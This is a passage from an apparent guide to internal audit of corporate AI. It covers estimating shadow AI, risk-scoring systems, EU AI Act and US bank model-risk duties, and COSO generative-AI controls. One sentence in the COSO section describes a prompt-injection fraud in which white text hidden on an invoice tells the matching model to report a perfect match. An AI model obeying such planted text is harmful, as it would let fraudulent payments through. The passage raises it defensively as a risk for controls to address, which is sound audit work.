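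The estimate can also be too high. If the inventory came from the logs and the survey asks staff only for tools "not yet in the inventory", the overlap will shrink because staff will leave out systems the logs already found. With 24 systems in common instead of 48, the estimate doubles to 400. Purchasing records and code searches also overlap too little, because one mostly finds AI that the company bought and the other AI that it built. The auditor may also miss matches when names differ, for example if the logs list a product under its vendor's name while the clerks call it "the matcher". If she overlooks eight true matches, she will estimate 240 systems and think that the company has found 160 of them, or 67%.

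Too much overlap is probably the more common problem, because large official systems tend to appear in every source while private workarounds appear in none. An auditor should therefore usually treat 200 as a minimum and 76% as a best case. She can improve the estimate by estimating bought software, in-house code and chatbots separately.

The auditor can also check the inventory without independent lists, though more slowly. She picks ten teams at random, goes through their work with them task by task, and writes down all the AI they use. If she finds 50 systems and 30 of them are in the inventory, the inventory covers about 60% of the company's AI systems. This works only if the teams are open with her, but she can at least watch them work.

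### How much shadow AI there is

Surveys show that many employees use AI without approval, but the figures range from about a fifth to well over half. The security company 1Password surveyed 5,200 knowledge workers in 2025 and found that 27% had used unapproved AI tools, according to Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*. The computer maker Lenovo found that between a fifth and a third of employees used AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees in twelve countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 staff, in December 2025 and January 2026, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.

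Other surveys found higher rates of unsanctioned use. The security firm BlackFog's survey of 2,000 employees in the UK and US, published in January 2026, found that 49% used unsanctioned AI. In the same survey, 86% used AI for work at least weekly, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). Cybernews found the highest rate, 59%, in an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed Americans, as MarketingProfs reported. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) uses a different measure. It reports that 44% of employees have used AI in ways that break company policy, which would include pasting customer data into an approved tool.

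The figures probably vary in large part because the surveys worded their questions differently and asked different groups of people. Commercial interest explains the variation less well. Several of these companies sell security or IT products and benefit from alarming figures, but 1Password does too, and it reported one of the lowest.

Records of employees' AI use avoid some of these problems. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers October 2024 to November 2025, found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, with or without permission, up from 15% the year before. Of the AI users on company devices, 67% used non-company accounts. If both figures describe the same group, about 30% of employees regularly use AI through such accounts, which is close to what 1Password and Lenovo found. Some of them may have their employer's permission, though, and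 the records do not cover personal phones.

Verizon also found, in data from software that detects sensitive material leaving a company, that using shadow AI had become the third most common non-malicious but harmful act by employees. Its share had grown fourfold in a year. Employees most often submitted source code, and 3.2% of the policy violations involved research and technical documents.

IBM's figures come from organisations that had already suffered a breach, so they don't measure how common shadow AI is elsewhere. TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* reports that the 2026 edition covered 602 such organisations. The share with security incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control*. Part of this rise may be because investigators now know to look for it. The companies' controls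 also weakened, with only 38% requiring the IT department's approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45%, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers said they used unapproved AI tools, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. The survey also found that 57% of respondents said their direct manager knew about their use and supported it. An auditor who asks department heads to declare their teams' AI is therefore asking people who may well use unapproved tools themselves and may think their own consent counts as approval.

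These surveys count employees rather than systems, so an employee with four unapproved tools appears once, and a hundred employees with the same tool appear a hundred times. The percentages are a reason to search for unapproved tools, but they cannot replace the estimate from two lists.

### Ranking the systems

An audit function could not examine 152 systems in a year. COSO names three things to consider when choosing controls for AI: the effect of a possible error, how fast the harm spreads and how hard the error is to detect. MAS's draft had firms assess impact, complexity and reliance, according to Waystone's *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). An auditor can combine these into five questions about each system:

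- How much harm does a wrong output do, and to whom?
- How far do people rely on the output without other evidence?
- How much does the system do before a person steps in?
- How hard is it to undo the result?
- How hard is it to notice the error?

Complexity matters here mostly because it makes errors harder to notice, so it isn't listed separately. Whether anyone would notice an error deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the manufacturer's system ranks a good applicant near the bottom, the recruiter never meets her and nothing reveals the mistake, whereas everyone knows within a month if the sales forecast is wrong.

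The scores below rate five of the manufacturer's systems from 1 (little concern) to 3 (serious concern). The audit team has 80 days for AI this year. It keeps 20 for an audit of AI governance across the company, including the inventory, and 10 in reserve, which leaves 50 for individual systems.

| System | Harm | Reliance | Autonomy | Hard to undo | Hard to notice | Total | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
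| Ranking job applicants | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 20 |
| Matching invoices | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Customer chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Sales forecast | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Meeting notes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The applicant system comes first even though a recruiter makes the final choice, because she chooses only among the applicants it ranks highest. Invoice matching gets a 2 for noticing errors because suppliers complain when they are underpaid but may keep quiet when they are overpaid. The company can easily reverse a wrong posting before it pays the supplier.

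The days are not proportional to the totals. A proportional split would give the meeting notes about 6 days, mostly wasted, and the applicant system about 14, which may be too few to test results for different groups of applicants. The sales planners already compare each forecast with actual sales, so the auditor needs only 4 days to check that they do this properly and act on the result.

### Do the scores give false precision?

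The obvious objection is that these numbers are opinions presented as measurements. The total counts a move from 2 to 3 on harm the same as a move from 2 to 3 on reversibility, but nobody has shown that they matter equally. Reliance and autonomy overlap, so the sum counts some of the same risk twice. Adding the scores also lets low scores on some criteria offset a very high score on another. For example, a system that suggests safe pressures for a boiler, with an engineer who checks each suggestion against the manual, might score 3 for harm and 1 for everything else. Its total of 7 would be below the sales forecast's 8, although a mistake could kill someone.

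The objection is valid for the totals, and an auditor should not tell the board that ranking applicants is 17% riskier than matching invoices. But she still has to decide how to use the 50 days. Without scores, she would make the same judgements, but nobody else could see or dispute them. With the table, the head of recruitment can argue, with evidence, that errors are easier to notice than the auditor thinks.

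She can also test how much the ranking depends on the exact scores. Doubling the weight of harm gives totals of 17, 14, 13, 10 and 7, in the same order. Leaving out autonomy also keeps the order, although the chatbot is then only one point ahead of the forecast. If each original total were off by up to a point, invoice matching and the chatbot might change places, but neither would fall below the forecast. She can therefore defend putting three systems in the upper group, but not the order of invoice matching and the chatbot. Invoice matching gets more days only because tracing orders, deliveries and payments takes longer.

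The boiler needs a separate rule, such as a short review of any system that scores 3 for harm, whatever its total. The auditor should also rescore a sample of systems herself, because owners supply most of the facts, and an owner who wants to avoid an audit may understate the harm a system could do.

### How much to take in at once

A company-wide governance audit checks whether the company names owners, approves new systems and keeps its inventory up to date. It covers all 152 systems, but in little depth, and good paperwork can hide bad practice, as it did at Equifax. It is still usually a sensible first audit, because the other kinds depend on knowing what systems exist and who owns them.

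Auditing a single system allows the most depth, because the auditor can test actual outputs, such as a sample of posted invoices. However, her conclusions do not apply to the company's other systems, such as a chatbot.

Tortosa Illana and colleagues build their guide around the business process. The auditor follows the work from start to finish, including the people and the ordinary software, and plans for the risks of the process as well as those of the AI. At the manufacturer, she would follow the process from purchase order to payment. A wrong posting does little harm if someone catches it before the payment run, but she couldn't tell whether anyone does by looking only at the matching system. She may also find a clerk using a chatbot that isn't on the company's list. This is probably the best use of the 16 days set aside for invoices.

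A theme audit tests one control across many systems. The auditor might pick 25 systems and trace the latest prompt change in each to an approval. If 20 of them have no record of who approved the change, the company needs a common rule, and the auditor has found this without the expense of 25 separate audits. However, this audit wouldn't show whether the systems produce correct output, such as accurate invoices.

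Tortosa Illana and colleagues also want auditors to be involved from the beginning, by auditing the design. If a company follows COSO's advice to list planned uses as well as active ones, its auditors will know about new systems early enough to do this. Before launch, auditors can judge only design effectiveness, so a favourable review doesn't justify skipping the system the following year.

### When to audit again

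A yearly audit plan goes out of date as the systems change. COSO wants companies to reassess a system's risk before a significant change takes effect. Its examples include new regulations and changes by the company or vendor to the model, training data, prompts, data connections, safety filters and links with other software. Auditors don't have time to review every reworded prompt. The system's owner and the technical team can handle most changes with new tests.

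A new audit, or at least a new risk score, makes sense when the answer to one of the five questions changes. This would happen if the manufacturer:

- used the invoice system for a new purpose, such as approving expense claims
- let it release payments as well as post invoices
- removed the clerks' review or cut it sharply
- replaced the model with a different one
- extended the system to another country with other tax rules
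- found that errors had gone over the agreed limit, or suffered a serious incident

Some of the worst changes happen outside the company. In one of COSO's case examples, a GenAI process recorded expected expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the model missed the change, and the monthly expense was left out of the accounts until someone noticed at month-end. Nobody had altered the system, so an auditor could not have found the problem in a change log. In another case, a vendor's update to its text-recognition software made a contract-reading tool less accurate. The legal team caught the problem in its quarterly monitoring and went back to the earlier version within 24 hours. Auditors therefore need the system's error figures as well as its change log.

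Small changes also add up. If the accounts manager lowers the threshold by one point every two months, no single change looks important, but the threshold falls from 95 to 90 in ten months. The auditor should compare the system with its state at the last audit, which is a good reason to keep old versions of the inventory entry.

These unplanned audits use the ten days in reserve. If any days are left near the end of the year, the auditor can use them to audit a randomly chosen low-ranked system, so that owners do not assume a low score guarantees that their system will not be audited.

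## Turning legal and supervisory duties into controls

Laws and supervisors supply some of the criteria that auditors would otherwise have to choose, but seldom in a testable form. A statute may require human oversight of an AI system without specifying what the human should look at, or for how long. Compliance staff work out the missing details. They identify the duty, decide which systems it covers, name an owner, set a control, keep evidence, test the control and report the result.

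### One duty, from the statute to the recruiter's screen

The manufacturer's system for ranking job applicants is a useful example, assuming the company is in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own names. Deployers, the companies that use the systems, have fewer duties. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The compliance officer treats these four as separate requirements, because a recruiter can be well trained but have no authority.

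The officer then goes through the inventory. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6 exempts some systems in the annex, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never one that profiles people. Ranking applicants by their likely suitability is profiling, so a system that does this cannot be exempt. The annex does not list matching invoices, forecasting sales or taking meeting notes. It does cover monitoring employees' performance, however, so the note-taking system would come within it if a manager began using the notes to assess staff. The officer therefore records why she classified each system as high-risk or not.

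Article 26 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Obligations for systems listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies the postponed rules as the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 26 is in the third. The postponement left some disclosure duties alone, including those on people who use AI to make deepfakes, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator. For a company that uses AI, the main dates are now:

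| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties, such as labelling deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 26, for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties, for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law |

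The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Waiting, which someone in the recruitment department will probably suggest, is risky because a vendor's update could end the exemption at short notice, and laws against discrimination in hiring already apply. Nobody can test a control's operating effectiveness until it has operated, so the manufacturer needs to start by about June 2027 if it wants six months of evidence by the deadline.

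The head of recruitment is the risk owner, so she answers for this duty too. The overseers are the recruiters who work with the rankings. They need authority in practice as well as in their job descriptions. If a recruiter can shortlist the third-ranked applicant on her own but needs a signature to shortlist the 300th, she has little authority to disagree with the system.

The recruiter's final choice is a weak control when she sees only the highest-ranked applicants. Suppose 1,200 people apply in a month and she reads the top 120. A better control would add 30 applications drawn at random from the other 1,080, hide all the scores, and have her judge the 150 together. At two minutes each, the extra applications would take an hour a month.

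If she would have shortlisted 3 of the 30, the system may be missing about 108 suitable applicants, or 10% of 1,080. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could be from about 20 to 290, so one month's result can warn of a problem but can't reliably measure its size. The head of recruitment should decide in advance what result would make her act and what she would do. She might have recruiters read the top 300 until the technical team finds the cause.

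The system itself should record who judged each application, when, and whether she changed her mind after seeing the ranking. Evidence that people must write up separately tends to be missing in busy months. Article 26 also obliges deployers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. That is shorter than a yearly audit cycle, so an auditor who arrives in November could find no logs from the spring. The manufacturer would do better to keep the logs until the next audit is finished, within the limits of data protection law.

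Compliance can check every month that the recruiters judged the random applications before they saw any scores. An auditor also needs to find out whether the recruiters would notice a bad ranking, which is harder because a year without overrides may mean that the system was right or that nobody was paying attention. To test this, she could take 20 old applications, put five of them in plainly wrong positions, and count how many of the five the recruiters move. Unlike a training certificate, which only shows attendance, this test gives some evidence of competence. The recruiters should know that such tests happen, but not when.

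Results go to the head of recruitment, and to senior executives if they pass the agreed limit. Some must also be reported outside the company. If the manufacturer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A recruiter who notices that the system ranks women lower therefore needs to know whom to call that day. The company also needs separate controls for two other duties in Article 26. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell applicants that the system is helping to decide about them.

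The method cannot determine what the law means. No court has ruled on how much competence is "necessary" under an article that does not yet apply, so the compliance officer has to record her interpretation and be ready to revise it.

### The US bank guidance of April 2026

Banks have been turning supervisors' expectations about models into controls for much longer. From 2011, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 on model risk management, the practice of listing, validating and monitoring models whose errors could cause losses or bad decisions. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, contains the new text, which also supersedes a 2021 statement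 on models that banks use to detect money laundering. In its bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on models and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

The guidance defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet's, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. A regression or neural network that estimates the chance of default is a model, but a rule that flags every cash deposit above $10,000 is not. The 2011 definition did not contain the word "complex", and Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) interprets the change as an attempt to reduce the number of systems covered.

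A model deserves attention in proportion to its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is the weight of the model's output in business decisions, and a bank can measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. A bank can limit its work on an immaterial model to identifying it and watching for changes that would make it material. The agencies treat inherent risk, which comes from a model's complexity, assumptions and data, separately from materiality. A simple model of a huge portfolio can therefore be material without being especially error-prone. The agencies also warn that an accurate model can be dangerous if people misuse it, and that several models may fail together if they share data or assumptions.

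Under the guidance, validators examine whether a model's design is sound, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as markets and customers change. They normally finish the first validation before anyone uses the model. If the need is urgent, the bank can start using the model earlier, with limits on use or closer monitoring. The people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

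Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review each model at least once a year, and boards or their delegates were to approve the model policies annually. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the new text contains neither expectation. Auditors who used to check whether a validation was overdue against a fixed twelve-month limit must now test against a frequency that the bank chose for itself. Assessing the bank's policy is therefore more important than before, since a bank can easily meet its own schedule if it requires validation only every five years.

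The guidance is "expected to be most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with many complex models may also need it. The agencies say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to Davis Polk, a law firm, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. Supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" resulting from poor model risk management.

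That reservation may be narrower than it looks. On 27 August the agencies issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices (OCC, *2026 Bulletins*, 2026). According to the title of the press release, the rule aims to prioritise material financial risks. A model that treats some customers badly without endangering the bank's finances would probably have to break a specific law before supervisors acted. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

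### Does the exclusion of generative AI leave a gap?

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI. In the same footnote, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the guidance excludes.

Some bankers and commentators see a gap. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old guidance, SR 11-7, suited language models badly, but objects to removing it without a replacement. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, a validator and performance limits. When several agents work on one process, each acts on another's output, so a bank could struggle to separate one agent's errors from the next's. Examiners will still ask how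 the bank tests and challenges these systems, and the bank will have to devise its own approach.

Others see a return to the general duty to manage risk. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that the agencies have not exempted generative AI, because banks' ordinary governance obligations still cover it. A second opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion on practical grounds. Validation before launch depends on the validator being able to learn how a model will behave. If a vendor keeps updating the model and staff keep finding new uses for it, a fixed framework would soon be outdated.

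The second reading is right that a duty exists, because the footnote states one. Consistent with that duty, examiners were asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. The first reading, however, identifies a real loss for anyone who has to give assurance. Under a general duty to manage risk, a customer chatbot needs controls, but an auditor has little to test them against. State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite direction from the agencies on agentic AI, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

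Despite the exclusion, validators must also test a generative tool's output when it feeds a model that the guidance covers. Suppose a language model reads business plans and extracts each borrower's expected revenue, which then goes into a model that estimates defaults. The guidance covers only the default model, but its validators must assess the quality of its inputs, so they have to test the extracted figures. A bank's inventory should therefore record where generative tools supply data to covered models.

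In April the agencies promised to ask for information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The American Bankers Association welcomed the plan, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Nearly eight months later, the request does not seem to have appeared. No such title is in the OCC's list of bulletins to 2 December or its *2026 News Releases* (2026), which run to 4 December. A joint request would normally be on both lists.

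In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The framework uses the administration's name for AI and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) wrote it with the help of AI and notes that a human reviewed and approved the text.

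The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, and the OCC bases the strength of controls on consequences rather than technical sophistication. The agency notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. This usefully corrects April's guidance, which leaves out both kinds of system. The framework also separates two kinds of oversight. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a human "in the loop" as someone who approves an output before the bank uses it, and a human "on the loop" as someone who monitors the system and can intervene in practice.

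A bank's auditors can use these components as criteria but not present them as requirements, because the framework creates no new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster stresses. The framework is the OCC's alone, so it does not commit the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

### The same tool in four other countries

A bank might use a language model to summarise loan files for its credit officers. In the United States, a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes this tool from the guidance, and it might have been outside anyway because a written summary is not a quantitative estimate. Supervisors elsewhere have mostly set a wider scope.

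| Supervisor | Main document | Generative AI and agents | Force and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies | SR 26-2 | Excluded | No criticism for non-compliance; since April 2026 |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority | SS1/23 | Covered if they meet a broad definition of a model | Supervisory expectation; since May 2024 |
| Canada's OSFI | Guideline E-23 | Covered; the definition names AI methods | Supervisory expectation; from May 2027 |
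| Monetary Authority of Singapore | AI risk management guidelines | Covered | Not legally binding; oversight requirements from October 2027 |
| Australian Prudential Regulation Authority | CPS 230 and CPS 234 | Covered without being named | Binding; in force |

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, wrote its supervisory statement SS1/23 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models. Its definition of a model allows qualitative output, so the loan summaries could count as model output. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying parts of the framework to complex rule-based methods that have a material effect on decisions. The US agencies exclude these methods. A named senior manager must be accountable for the whole framework.

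Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. OSFI's definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods, and the "results" a model produces need not be numbers. A Canadian bank would therefore put the loan summariser in its model inventory and rate its risk. With a definition this broad, validators must also deal with every drafting assistant, which leaves them less time for the default model unless the bank's risk ratings are good.

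Singapore's MAS chose to write guidelines specifically for AI, and its draft covered generative AI and agents. Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS may consider whether a financial firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. This is almost the opposite of the American promise not to criticise firms for non-compliance.

Australia's regulator, APRA, applies the same legally binding standards to AI as to other technology, with CPS 230 covering operational risk and CPS 234 information security. Under these standards, an Australian bank would ask how far its lending depends on the summariser, how long it could manage without it, and what customer information the tool can reach. These are sensible audit questions, but they do not cover whether the summaries are accurate, so the bank has to derive that test from its general duty to control operational risk.

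It would be cheaper for an international bank to apply the widest definition to its inventory and then vary the depth of validation than to run five separate programmes. The inventory would list the loan summariser once and note which supervisors' expectations apply to it.

### What prosecutors ask

The manufacturer has no banking supervisor, but US prosecutors would examine its compliance programme if it came under criminal investigation. They use the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* when deciding whether to bring charges, what penalty to seek and whether to impose an outside monitor. Its three basic questions are whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

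In September 2024, the department added questions about AI, both in the business and in the compliance programme itself. Prosecutors may ask how the company assesses the effect of AI on its ability to obey criminal law, and whether it manages that risk together with its other risks. They may also ask what controls keep AI trustworthy, reliable and within its intended purpose, and how the company prevents insiders from misusing it. Other questions cover how quickly the company can detect and correct a bad decision by an AI system, and how it trains employees.

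One unusually specific question is what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess its AI. Most companies would have trouble answering. The manufacturer could point to the 150 applications that its recruiters judge without seeing the scores. For invoices, it would need to know how often clerks made wrong matches before it introduced the system, and those records may be gone. A compliance officer who reads the question before launch can have someone measure the old process first.

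When she announced the changes, Nicole Argentieri, who then led the department's Criminal Division, gave the example of false approvals and documents generated by AI. At the manufacturer, such a document might be a forged delivery note that supports a forged invoice. Prosecutors also compare the technology a company uses to find business with the technology it uses to detect wrongdoing, so a company with forty AI systems in sales and a spreadsheet in compliance would have trouble justifying the difference.

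None of this is legally required, and a company that is never investigated never has to answer these questions. But they apply to companies of every kind, and because they concern results, a policy document answers few of them.

### Where the law names internal audit

The AI Act assigns duties of oversight, monitoring and record-keeping, but it does not require a company that uses AI to have internal auditors. Directors can hardly know whether these measures work unless someone independent checks them, but the Act leaves directors to draw that conclusion, as do the US rules that require managers to assess controls over financial reporting. The New York Stock Exchange's listing rules require every listed company to have an internal audit function that assesses risk management and internal control, though they do not mention AI.

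SR 26-2 addresses internal audit only where a bank's auditors take part in model risk management. Those auditors should generally evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies, rather than repeat the validators' work. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's comparison, the 2011 guidance went further by having audit findings about models go to the board or its delegate. The OCC's November framework lists internal audit, as an illustration, among its sixteen components. In the UK, the PRA expects internal audit to assess the model risk framework periodically.

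The firmest provisions are in rules about technology in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. It requires all but the smallest firms to conduct regular internal audits of how they manage technology risk, using auditors with enough knowledge of the subject. In Australia, CPS 234 requires internal audit to review the design and operating effectiveness of information security controls, including those that outside suppliers maintain. CPS 230 requires internal audit to review any proposed material outsourcing of a critical operation. At least one of these provisions will usually cover an AI system that a bank relies on, although none is specifically about AI.

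The AI Act also involves internal audit at European banks, though indirectly. Article 26 treats a financial institution as having met its duty to monitor a high-risk system if it complies with the governance rules in EU financial law, which call for internal audit. A bank that uses AI to score consumers' credit can therefore expect its auditors to examine how it monitors the system.

The manufacturer's head of audit has no such provision to cite, so she has to persuade the board to include the applicant system in the audit plan because of the harm it could do to applicants and the company. Once it is included, she can use Article 26 as the audit criterion and the recruiters' 30 random applications as material to test.

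## Control objectives for AI and the controls that meet them

Article 26 gives the manufacturer's auditor a criterion for the applicant system, but no comparable law covers invoice matching. For that, she can start with COSO's February 2026 guidance, which applies a framework that finance departments already use.

### Five components of control

COSO's 2013 framework divides internal control into five components, which contain 17 principles. In the new guidance, COSO keeps all of them and describes what they mean for generative AI.

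The control environment is the set of rules, responsibilities and skills that the other components depend on. COSO calls for a policy on what data staff may enter, training suited to each role, and performance goals that include accuracy and compliance as well as adoption. If the accounts manager's bonus depends only on how many invoices the system posts by itself, she has a reason to lower the threshold.

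Risk assessment begins with deciding whether generative AI is the right tool. Some suppliers send electronic invoices in a standard format, and a program with fixed rules can read those more reliably than generative AI can. COSO also wants companies to consider new kinds of fraud, including crafted prompts. For example, a supplier could add white text to an invoice's white background, instructing the model to report a perfect match.

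Control activities are the checks themselves. COSO treats prompts, models and thresholds as settings that need restricted access and documented approval, like any other part of a company's technology. Information and communication means that people who use an output know where it came from and how far to trust it, so the company keeps the prompt, the input, the output, the model version and any confidence score.

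Monitoring shows whether the controls still work. COSO recommends measuring accuracy and exceptions continuously and also conducting separate periodic reviews, because staff who look at a dashboard every day may not notice a gradual decline.

### Eight types of capability

COSO sorts uses of generative AI by what the system does, since product names change too quickly to be useful. Each type has its own risks, controls, measures and documents. The table gives one risk and one control for each type.

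| Capability | Example of a risk | Control that COSO suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | The system misreads a poor scan | Two people review each new document layout before use |
| Transforming and combining data | A changed format makes values disappear | Compare the data before and after |
| Processing transactions | The threshold creeps downwards | Several people approve any change |
| Coordinating workflows | A task goes to someone who should not do it | Simulate new routing rules before release |
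| Judgement and forecasting | A forecast uses outdated terms | Compare forecasts with results, and with another model's |
| Monitoring for anomalies | Staff get so many alerts that they miss a real one | Set expiry dates on rules that suppress alerts |
| Retrieving and summarising | A source stops updating and the summary omits something | Check that sources are fresh, and require citations |
| Working with people through chat | An employee enters confidential data | Filter prompts, and verify outputs before official use |

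The category names are not entirely settled. *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026) lists "regulatory intelligence" where COSO's own table has retrieval and summarising, so a company that adopts the categories should define them in writing.

The invoice system extracts data and processes transactions, so it needs controls from at least two profiles. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) warns that assessing capabilities separately can miss errors in the handoff between them. Suppose a German invoice shows €1.250, which means 1,250 euros. The model copies the figure correctly, but the posting software reads it as 1.25 euros. Both pass when tested separately, because the software's test uses amounts in its own format. An auditor finds the error only by following the invoice through both steps.

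### What it takes to validate an output

COSO's rule is that AI outputs are claims needing validation. TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance* points out that a generative AI application has no independent way to verify its own outputs. The evidence therefore has to come from outside the system. For an invoice, that means using the purchase order and the delivery record rather than the confidence score.

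COSO lists five approaches to validation. People can redo the work or review a sample of exceptions. The company can test the system on a prepared set of cases, compare its outputs with those of another model or a fixed calculation, watch the outputs for unusual patterns, or bring in an outside reviewer.

These approaches vary widely in how strong their evidence is. A second model costs little to run, but it may misread the same smudged digit as the first, so agreement between the two can be weaker evidence than it appears. A fixed calculation is better where one exists. If the lines on an invoice do not add up to the total the system extracted, something is wrong, even if the model's confidence score was high.

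COSO ties the amount of human checking to the risk, so the rule does not require a person to check everything. At three minutes each, checking all 5,000 invoices would take 250 hours a month, and the company would have little reason to keep the system.

### Reliance in financial reporting

The company records invoices as debts in its accounts, so the matching system also affects internal control over financial reporting. Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on AI when management depends on the AI's outputs as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control is well designed or works.

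COSO explains the definition of reliance with two examples. In the first, an AI system matches journal entries, the individual records in a company's accounts, to their supporting documents, and a manager reviews and approves the posting using only the AI's output. This is reliance, even though a person approved it. In the second, the AI suggests matches, and the control owner repeats the matching for all items or a sample and documents the result. COSO does not count this as reliance.

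When a company relies on AI, COSO expects the evidence to meet the usual standard for financial reporting controls. The company must document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. If the company does not rely on AI, the evidence can be proportionately lighter.

The company relies on the invoice system's AI for some invoices and may not for others. Suppose 3,800 of the month's 5,000 invoices score above 95. The system posts these without human review, so the company relies on the AI for them. Clerks handle the other 1,200. If they find the right order themselves, the company doesn't rely on the AI for those invoices, but if they just click to accept the suggested order, it relies on the AI for all 5,000. An auditor can check the time stamps, since a clerk who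 approves an invoice eight seconds after opening it has probably not looked up the order.

Crowe's *AI for ICFR* (2026) makes a similar distinction and describes the evidence an auditor should expect in each case. When a person approves every output, the evidence is a sign-off, a repeated match or other documented support. When people only monitor an automated process, the evidence is exception logs, adjustment history, the rules for setting thresholds and proof that someone resolved alerts in time.

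The words "all or a sample" are a weak point in COSO's second example. A control owner who repeats 10 matches out of 3,800 still depends on the AI for the other 3,790. Her sample may justify that dependence, but it does not remove it. Since non-reliance requires less evidence, managers have a reason to claim it after checking only a very small sample. An auditor would be wise to treat the company as relying on the AI for the untested items.

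### A control table for the invoice system

The following table combines COSO's suggestions with the duties of the manufacturer's staff. A preventive control stops an error from taking effect, a detective control finds one that has already happened, and a corrective control repairs the damage.

| Risk | Control objective | Control | Evidence | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality: the system matches invoices to cancelled orders | Order and supplier records are complete and current | Prevents: a nightly comparison with the purchasing system halts posting if the records differ | Comparison results; how staff resolved differences | Share of records that differ |
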